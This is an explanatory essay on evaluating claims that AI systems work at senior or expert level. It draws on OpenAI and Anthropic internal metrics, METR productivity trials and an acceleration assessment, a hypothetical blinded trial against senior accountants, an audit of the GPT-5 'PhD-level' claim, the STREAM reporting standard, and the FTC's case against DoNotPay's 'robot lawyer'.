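The volume figures kept rising. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day. Switching to more expensive models can raise the dollar figure even if the agents do no more work.

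Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose and defined the goal, measured its own progress and judged its own success, and that outsiders cannot check the work. This is a serious weakness. OpenAI published the definition with the result, so nobody outside the company could have objected beforehand that it was too easy. It also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

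In OpenAI's defence, its own report provides much of the evidence against a stronger reading. The company called its measurements preliminary, warned that overall progress would probably be slower than the figures suggest, and said the amount of code was easy to count but hard to interpret. It also wants the law to require AI companies to track such measures publicly. An outside evaluator with access to the records could settle most of the dispute by grading a random sample of the tasks.

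OpenAI's records also allow a comparison between benchmark results and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate that the best model on September 1 had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam's central estimate for real tasks inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which makes the benchmark estimate 133 times as long. The gap is 33-fold when Naam compares the same models on both measures.

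Differences in method explain some of this gap. The longer horizon is extrapolated from general capability scores, and real workloads may include tasks that nobody could finish as written. A person who needed a colleague's help would also fail a test that counts only unassisted successes. But even if these differences together explained a factor of ten, the horizon at work would still be less than a third of the one estimated from benchmarks.

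By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would need to do them, so thousands of trivial jobs can't dominate the result. This makes the count a better measure than running time. But the count relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and a system that works from a broad prompt under supervision could still be at a fairly junior level.

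### Trials with working developers

A field trial can deal with selection by randomly deciding when people can use AI. METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they regularly contributed to. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had described every task before METR assigned them, they couldn't pick easier ones for the AI.

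The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and *IACDM* (2026) reports that afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

The slowdown is out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025. It also applied to people working on code they knew extremely well, where an assistant helps least. But the gap between impression and measurement still matters for any assessor who relies on staff surveys, because experienced people judging their own work soon after doing it got the direction of the effect wrong.

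METR ran a follow-up with newer models and concluded in its February report that the models do speed developers up, but that the study's design had become unreliable (METR, 2026). Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. The raw data therefore probably understated the speedup.

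Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. If a developer supervises agents on four tasks during the same hour and records an hour for each, the trial counts four hours of work when she did only one.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, avoids both problems. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. All participants had the same task, making a model-training program run faster, and METR counted only their eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 had after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

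Because METR chose the task, this design loses one of the main advantages of real work. The pilot also compares one model with another, both used by people, so it can't show how either model compares with human researchers. It could if one group worked with a senior colleague instead of a model, but few companies would lend out their senior staff for that.

### Code, releases and downloads

Employers care more about what the company produces than about how long a task takes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed program changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The number per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

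The second result is reassuring, since careless work would probably have led to more reversals. But developers told to double their number of changes can split one change into two, and a firm reverses a change only if someone notices a fault in it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with software releases and downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone has to decide which code is worth releasing, test it and fit it into a product, and users have to want the result. More code doesn't help much with any of this, and companies give much of this work to senior people.

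Broader records suggest that some of the extra code makes more work for reviewers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains. A developer who writes twice as much code at the same quality will have twice as many bugs, so the rise in bugs per developer is weak evidence that quality fell. The rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying because volume can't explain it. He and colleagues found no decline in quality at their firm, which may have had better reviewers or may not have reversed changes that caused minor incidents.

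Published research needs the same checking. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A count of manuscripts on the day of release would have included the three that were later withdrawn.

A calculation by METR (2026) shows how a huge increase in code can become a moderate increase in research output. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code on average. In the simplest version of METR's model, a researcher's total output rises by

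U = 8^β

where β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If researchers had spent half their time coding, U would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If they had spent a quarter of it, U would be about 1.7. The simple version makes an assumption about how easily extra code can make up for less of other work, such as reading and planning, but the answer hardly depends on it. With β at one half, making code a much poorer or much better substitute (an elasticity of 0.5 or 2) changes the result only to about 2.7 or 2.9.

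Even this increase doesn't mean that AI did the work of a senior researcher. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. That extra work included useful but minor tasks, such as dashboards and small repairs, which a senior specialist would rarely have been hired to do.

### Faster research without senior AI

Evidence that AI makes an entire laboratory faster may not show that the AI works at a high level. The best available evidence of such a speedup is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI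 use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

Using Anthropic's version of the Rosetta Stone index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

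METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR had no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against, so this estimate doesn't come from a controlled experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

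Even if AI has made research twice as fast, the AI need not be working at a senior level. Suppose a researcher spends one week choosing an experiment, engineers spend six weeks building it, and computers take three weeks to run it.

| | Choosing | Building | Running | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 week | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | – |
| AI builds eight times as fast | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 4.75 | 2.1 times |
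| AI chooses five times as fast, equally well | 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 9.2 | 1.1 times |

In the second row, AI more than doubles the pace without making any of the senior researcher's decisions. In the third, it takes over those decisions completely and the laboratory barely notices. A large acceleration can therefore come from a great deal of junior work, and a system that really does work at a senior level might produce only a small one. (If the system also chose better experiments, progress could speed up without any project getting shorter.)

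To find out which row is closer to the truth, an assessor would have to trace where the important ideas came from. OpenAI tried this on a small scale for its November report. Staff said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, although one researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Interviews inside one company are thin evidence, but these concern the senior part of the work, which can't be separated out by measuring the speed of the whole laboratory.

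### A trial of a senior-level claim

A direct test would give an AI system the same responsibilities as senior specialists and compare the results. For example, to test a developer's claim that its system can do the work of a senior tax accountant, ten firms might each enroll 60 clients who have agreed to have either the system or a senior accountant handle their taxes.

**Assignment.** Each firm pairs clients of similar size and complexity. A coin toss decides which client in each pair goes to the system and which goes to one of the firm's three participating senior accountants. Each accountant has ten trial clients. The system answers its clients' messages, prepares their accounts, plans ahead and instructs junior staff. The accountants use their usual software, without AI.

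The firms fix the list of clients before the tosses, so nobody can hold back the ones that seem especially suitable for AI, as some of METR's developers did with their tasks. If a partner later takes a client away from the system, that client still counts as a failure in the system's results, because leaving such clients out would remove the cases the system couldn't handle.

The trial lasts a full tax year because a plan made in spring may not go wrong until December. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, so a failure would be weak evidence about its newest one. The firms can reduce this problem by saving the clients' original files and messages and giving them to later models. This would test only the desk work, because the later models couldn't ask the clients new questions.

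**Supervision log.** The same partner supervises both groups and writes down every intervention, with the minutes it took and whether it answered a question, corrected a mistake or took over the job. The partner knows which work comes from the system and may check it more closely than necessary. To allow for this, a second partner fully checks a random sample from both groups. After a year, the average for each client might look like this, with invented numbers:

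| Human time per client | AI system | Senior accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant's own work | 0 hours | 20 hours |
| Partner answers questions | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Partner checks work | 4 | 1 |
| Partner corrects or redoes work | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8 hours | 22 hours |

A developer could truthfully advertise that the system saves 14 hours per client. But it needs four times as much of the partner's time as a senior accountant does, so by this measure it doesn't work at a senior level. It might not save money either. If a partner's hour costs the firm $400 and an accountant's costs $100, the system costs $3,200 per client before computing costs, compared with $2,800 for the accountant and her supervision.

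**Blinded outcome.** Senior accountants from other firms grade the work without knowing who or what did it. An assistant first puts everything into the same layout and removes names and telltale phrases. The graders rate each client's file from 0 to 100 and separately count serious errors. They can't do a blind pairwise comparison because the two groups have different clients, so there are no two versions of the same file. They grade the drafts as well as the final versions, since the final versions include the partner's corrections. Clients will know whether they dealt with a machine, so the firms report client satisfaction separately.

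With 300 clients in each group, the result would be fairly precise, though less so than the number suggests. Clients of the same accountant share her strengths and weaknesses. If the correlation between their ratings is 0.1 and each accountant has ten clients, the effective number of clients is smaller by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, which leaves about 158. Suppose the same factor applies to the system's clients, because they also share firms and partners. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is then

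1.96 × 15 × √(2 ÷ 158) = 3.3 points

Before the trial starts, the firms and the developer agree on what counts as success. The whole confidence interval for the system's average rating must lie above a threshold set five points below the accountants' average. The system's drafts must contain no more serious errors than the accountants' drafts and take up at most 25 percent more of the partner's time. The system in the example would fail the supervision requirement however good its files were. The firms might still use it for simple returns, where a junior accountant could check its work at a quarter of the partner's rate.

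## Auditing a published claim

Few people who read that an AI system works like a senior specialist can run a year-long trial to find out. A buyer, journalist or official usually has only what the developer published and what other people have measured. That is often enough to judge the claim, in six steps:

1. Find the exact words, and note who said them and where.
2. Trace them to a measurement.
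3. Fill in the six parts of the claim, from the system and its scaffold to the threshold.
4. Mark whatever the developer hasn't published.
5. Look for results from people outside the company.
6. Write the strongest sentence that the evidence supports.

An audit starts with the exact words of the claim because an auditor who starts with the scores may check a more modest claim than the developer made. It ends with the strongest sentence the evidence supports because saying only that nobody has proved anything doesn't help someone deciding whether to buy the system.

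### "PhD-level" at the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. On the livestream, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand" (Associated Press, *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*, 2025). In an earlier briefing, he said that it "really feels like" talking to such an expert (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). In the written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI promises "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". The announcement uses "PhD-level" in a passage about tone, which describes the model as flattering users less and using fewer unnecessary emojis.

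The claim in the briefing is about an impression, which is hard to refute. The livestream version is the one to audit because it applies to every field and includes the word "legitimate" to describe the expertise.

In the fuller quotation in Smith (2025), Altman likened GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student, so "PhD-level" was the next step in a comparison of OpenAI's own models. The comparison describes progress, but it doesn't identify any test on which GPT-5 reached the level of a PhD.

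An auditor has to look for that test among the results in the announcement.

| Test | GPT-5's result | What it shows about PhD-level expertise |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for high-school students | 94.6%, without tools | Little, because the usual contestants haven't started university |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 74.9% | A useful skill, with no human score to compare it with |
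| MMMU, university-level questions with images | 84.2% | Knowledge expected of students |
| HealthBench Hard, difficult health questions | 46.2% | Performance against criteria that doctors wrote, with no doctor's score |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, without tools | A higher score than experts with PhDs had achieved |
| An unnamed internal test covering more than 40 occupations | At least as good as experts "in roughly half the cases" | A direct comparison with professionals, though most of their jobs don't require a PhD |

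The notes under such results matter as much as the scores. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones it had validated on its own computers. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71 percent. OpenAI also reported that experts preferred GPT-5 pro's answers to the ordinary reasoning version's in 67.8 percent of comparisons. Both sets of answers came from OpenAI's models, so the result doesn't show how either model compares with a person.

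The occupational test was probably an early version of GDPval, which OpenAI published the following month. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives GPT-5's share of wins and ties on GDPval as 38.8 percent, well short of half. The August figure wasn't necessarily wrong, because OpenAI may have changed the tasks or the graders afterward. But an outsider can't check how an unnamed test works, as they can with GDPval.

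With the measurements in hand, the auditor can fill in the six parts.

| Part | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and scaffold | Results for GPT-5 and GPT-5 pro, with the models set to reason at length | Results for ChatGPT's default setting, in which software chooses between a fast model and a slower one |
| Class of tasks | "Anything" in the claim, and six kinds of test in the announcement | Original research, the main work of a doctorate, and most other fields |
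| Reference group | "PhD-level expert" | The experts' field, experience and number |
| Working conditions | No tools for the model in mathematics and science | What the human experts could use, and how long they had |
| Measure | Correct answers, and comparisons with professionals' work | Any measure of what it is like to talk to an expert |
| Threshold | None | The result at which a model counts as "PhD-level" |

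The first row matters to anyone who used the free version. OpenAI said that its high-effort setting was the upper bound of what users might experience, that only Pro subscribers got GPT-5 pro, and that a smaller model took over when free users reached their limit. The model available "on demand" was therefore not always the one described as "PhD-level".

Altman's claim of expertise in "anything" is hard to reconcile with the more careful wording of OpenAI's announcement, where the company said that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional". OpenAI's defenders could point out that he was speaking at a product launch, where few people expect a list of test conditions, but many more people probably heard the slogan than read the announcement.

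Outside evidence on GPT-5 was mixed. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about two hours, far short of a doctoral project, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. The BBC quoted the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who suspected that the launch might be "mostly marketing", and its own correspondent, who tried GPT-5 before the launch and found it more of an evolution than a revolution. An auditor shouldn't treat either opinion as a measurement, any more than an executive's.

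The strongest sentence that this evidence supports is roughly:

*On multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GPT-5 pro scores higher than experts with PhDs have, and on self-contained office tasks, GPT-5 at high effort matches or beats experienced professionals about four times in ten.*

This is still impressive for 2025, but it leaves out research and most academic fields. It also leaves out much office work, because Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require proprietary software or access to personal information. An accountant, for example, needs both to prepare an ordinary tax return.

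The second half of the sentence is now out of date, because by April 2026 the best models matched or beat professionals more than eight times in ten. OpenAI also improved its wording. It said GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work tasks", which names a reference group and limits the tasks. In mathematics, "PhD-level" now understates what AI can do, since it has proved conjectures that no human expert had managed to prove. "In anything" remains unsupported, because experts still found serious weaknesses in the newest models' research judgement in November 2026.

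### What a report should say about its experts

The blanks in the GPT-5 table would be easy to fill if developers followed a reporting standard. Researchers from METR, GovAI and other organisations wrote one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its requirements for human baselines would suit an accounting test just as well.

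A developer that compares a model with people has to state how many people took part and what qualified them. For experts, it must also give their specific field and their education or experience. To get the full point, it has to explain how it recruited participants and disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing them all from one research group. Small or badly recruited groups can produce misleading results, and "expert" can mean so many things that readers can't interpret a comparison without knowing which kind of expert took the test.

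Two more criteria cover the experts' results and working conditions. For the results, the developer reports the experts' scores with a margin of error, and any difference between their test and the model's. For the conditions, it reports how much time the experts had and used, what they could look up, and how it motivated them. The researchers worry that tired or poorly paid experts will score too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. In an advertisement, the same low scores would exaggerate the product's ability.

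The developer's own report has to include all of this, even if somebody else tested the people and published the details elsewhere. Including it could have prevented much of the confusion over the expert scores on GPQA.

OpenAI described a PhD comparison group in the month it launched GPT-5. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps of any they had taken from a publication, so that a model couldn't find the answers online. Each procedure came with three questions. Twelve other experts with PhDs then took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as a rough threshold for models.

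This is far more informative than "PhD-level expert in anything". It also shows how odd the phrase can be, because most of these PhDs answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. The description would lose points under the standard because it doesn't specify the twelve experts' fields, how OpenAI recruited them or how long they had, although a couple of sentences could have supplied those details.

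A developer also has to state what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it told anyone this beforehand. This would be a good requirement for level claims, because if no score would have stopped OpenAI from calling GPT-5 "PhD-level", the tests weren't its reason for doing so.

Under the standard, the researchers grade only the reporting, so a developer could describe a bad test in full and get every point. A high mark therefore doesn't mean that a claim is true, though a reader would at least be able to see that the test was bad.

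### The robot lawyer

Companies must follow advertising law, whereas reporting standards are voluntary. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, applied that law to DoNotPay's claim about the level at which its AI worked. The company sold an online subscription, at one time for $36 every two months, and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer".

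According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It hired no lawyers to check the features' quality, and its staff hadn't tested the documents and advice that most of them produced. A person who wanted to sue for assault could enter only a short phrase about what had happened. If they added a question or concern, the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply whatever they wrote, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. A lawyer would at least have asked when the assault took place, since the time limit for suing might have passed.

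DoNotPay's website also displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, which called the robot's work "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. The FTC traced it to a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper lets young people publish their writing. Any careful reader could have discovered the quotation's source, but only someone with access to the company's records could have established that it had done no testing.

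DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In January 2025 the FTC voted 5–0 to approve the final order, which required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

The most useful part of the FTC's *Decision and Order* for assessing claims about an AI system's level is its rule on evidence. DoNotPay may not claim that a service "performs a Professional Service like a professional in the relevant field" unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" that it is true. This evidence must draw on the expertise of professionals in that field, and there must be enough of it in light of everything else that is known. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated it objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The rule covers accounting, engineering,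 medicine and scientific research as well as law.

Suppose DoNotPay now wanted to advertise a robot accountant. A high score on a benchmark popular with AI developers might not be enough, because the methods have to be acceptable to accountants. A blind comparison with licensed accountants on real client files would be much stronger evidence, if the company ran it before the advertisement appeared. The company also couldn't rely on one good result and ignore three bad ones. It has to keep the studies that contradict a claim, along with those that support it, for five years after it last makes the claim.

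The order lasts at least 20 years, but it binds only DoNotPay. Because the company settled, no court decided how much testing a claim like this needs. Other companies still have reason to pay attention, because Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry. The case's implications for a remark like Altman's are less clear, because American law tolerates boasts too vague for customers to take literally. "Like talking to an expert" might count as such a boast, while a promise to draft legal documents as a lawyer would is much more specific.

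The commissioners didn't object to software that does lawyers' work. Ferguson doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly against a system that gave accurate advice. Holyoak and Khan (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, Joined by Chair Lina M. Khan*, hoped that AI would make many services cheaper and argued that removing deception lets honest firms compete. A company that has paid for a proper test benefits when its rivals can't make the same claim without testing.

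The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the order to also require audits before and after release, including independent ones. The FTC (2025) replied that the rule on evidence was sufficient without them. For advertising, this is reasonable, since a company that doesn't want to test its product can stop making the claim. But the evidence stays in the company's files. The FTC can demand it within ten days, while a customer who reads the advertisement has no right to see it.

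### What outside reviewers need to see

An independent reviewer can partly close that gap, if the developer allows it. The reviewer needs the system that customers will get, including its scaffold, and the tasks, answers, grading instructions and each human participant's score. The developer should also list every relevant test it ran, because a reviewer who sees only the published tests can't tell whether the developer chose them for their results. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because it had seen the questions.

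Reviewers also need time and the right to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report how long their own safety teams had to consider the results before release, because in some past releases they had only hours or days. An outside reviewer who gets a model three days before launch can do little more than repeat the developer's figures.

Reviewers can often check a claim by regrading a random sample of the work instead of repeating the whole test. Suppose a developer reports that its accounting system made serious errors in two of 200 client files, but the true number is 20. A reviewer who regrades 60 files chosen at random has a 97 percent chance of drawing at least three of those 20, which is enough to disprove the developer's figure if the reviewer recognises the errors. The developer must hand over the files unaltered and let the reviewer choose which ones to check.

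Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed answer about modifying a virus could help someone make a weapon, client files contain private information, and published test questions can leak into training data. A full description of the scaffold might give competitors something that took years to develop.

The standard lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report what it saw. Developers can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, so the confirmation should state who chose and paid the reviewer, what the developer refused to show, whether the developer could have blocked publication, and whether the missing material could change the conclusion. METR did something similar when it disclosed Anthropic's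 redactions in its assessment of the company's research.

These reasons for secrecy apply much less to the human side of a level claim. A developer can report that it tested twelve accountants with an average of ten years' experience, recruited them through an agency and gave them two days per file. These details don't identify anyone or help anyone build a weapon. If the developer advertises "senior-accountant level" but won't say what kind of accountants it tested, a buyer should assume that it didn't test any.
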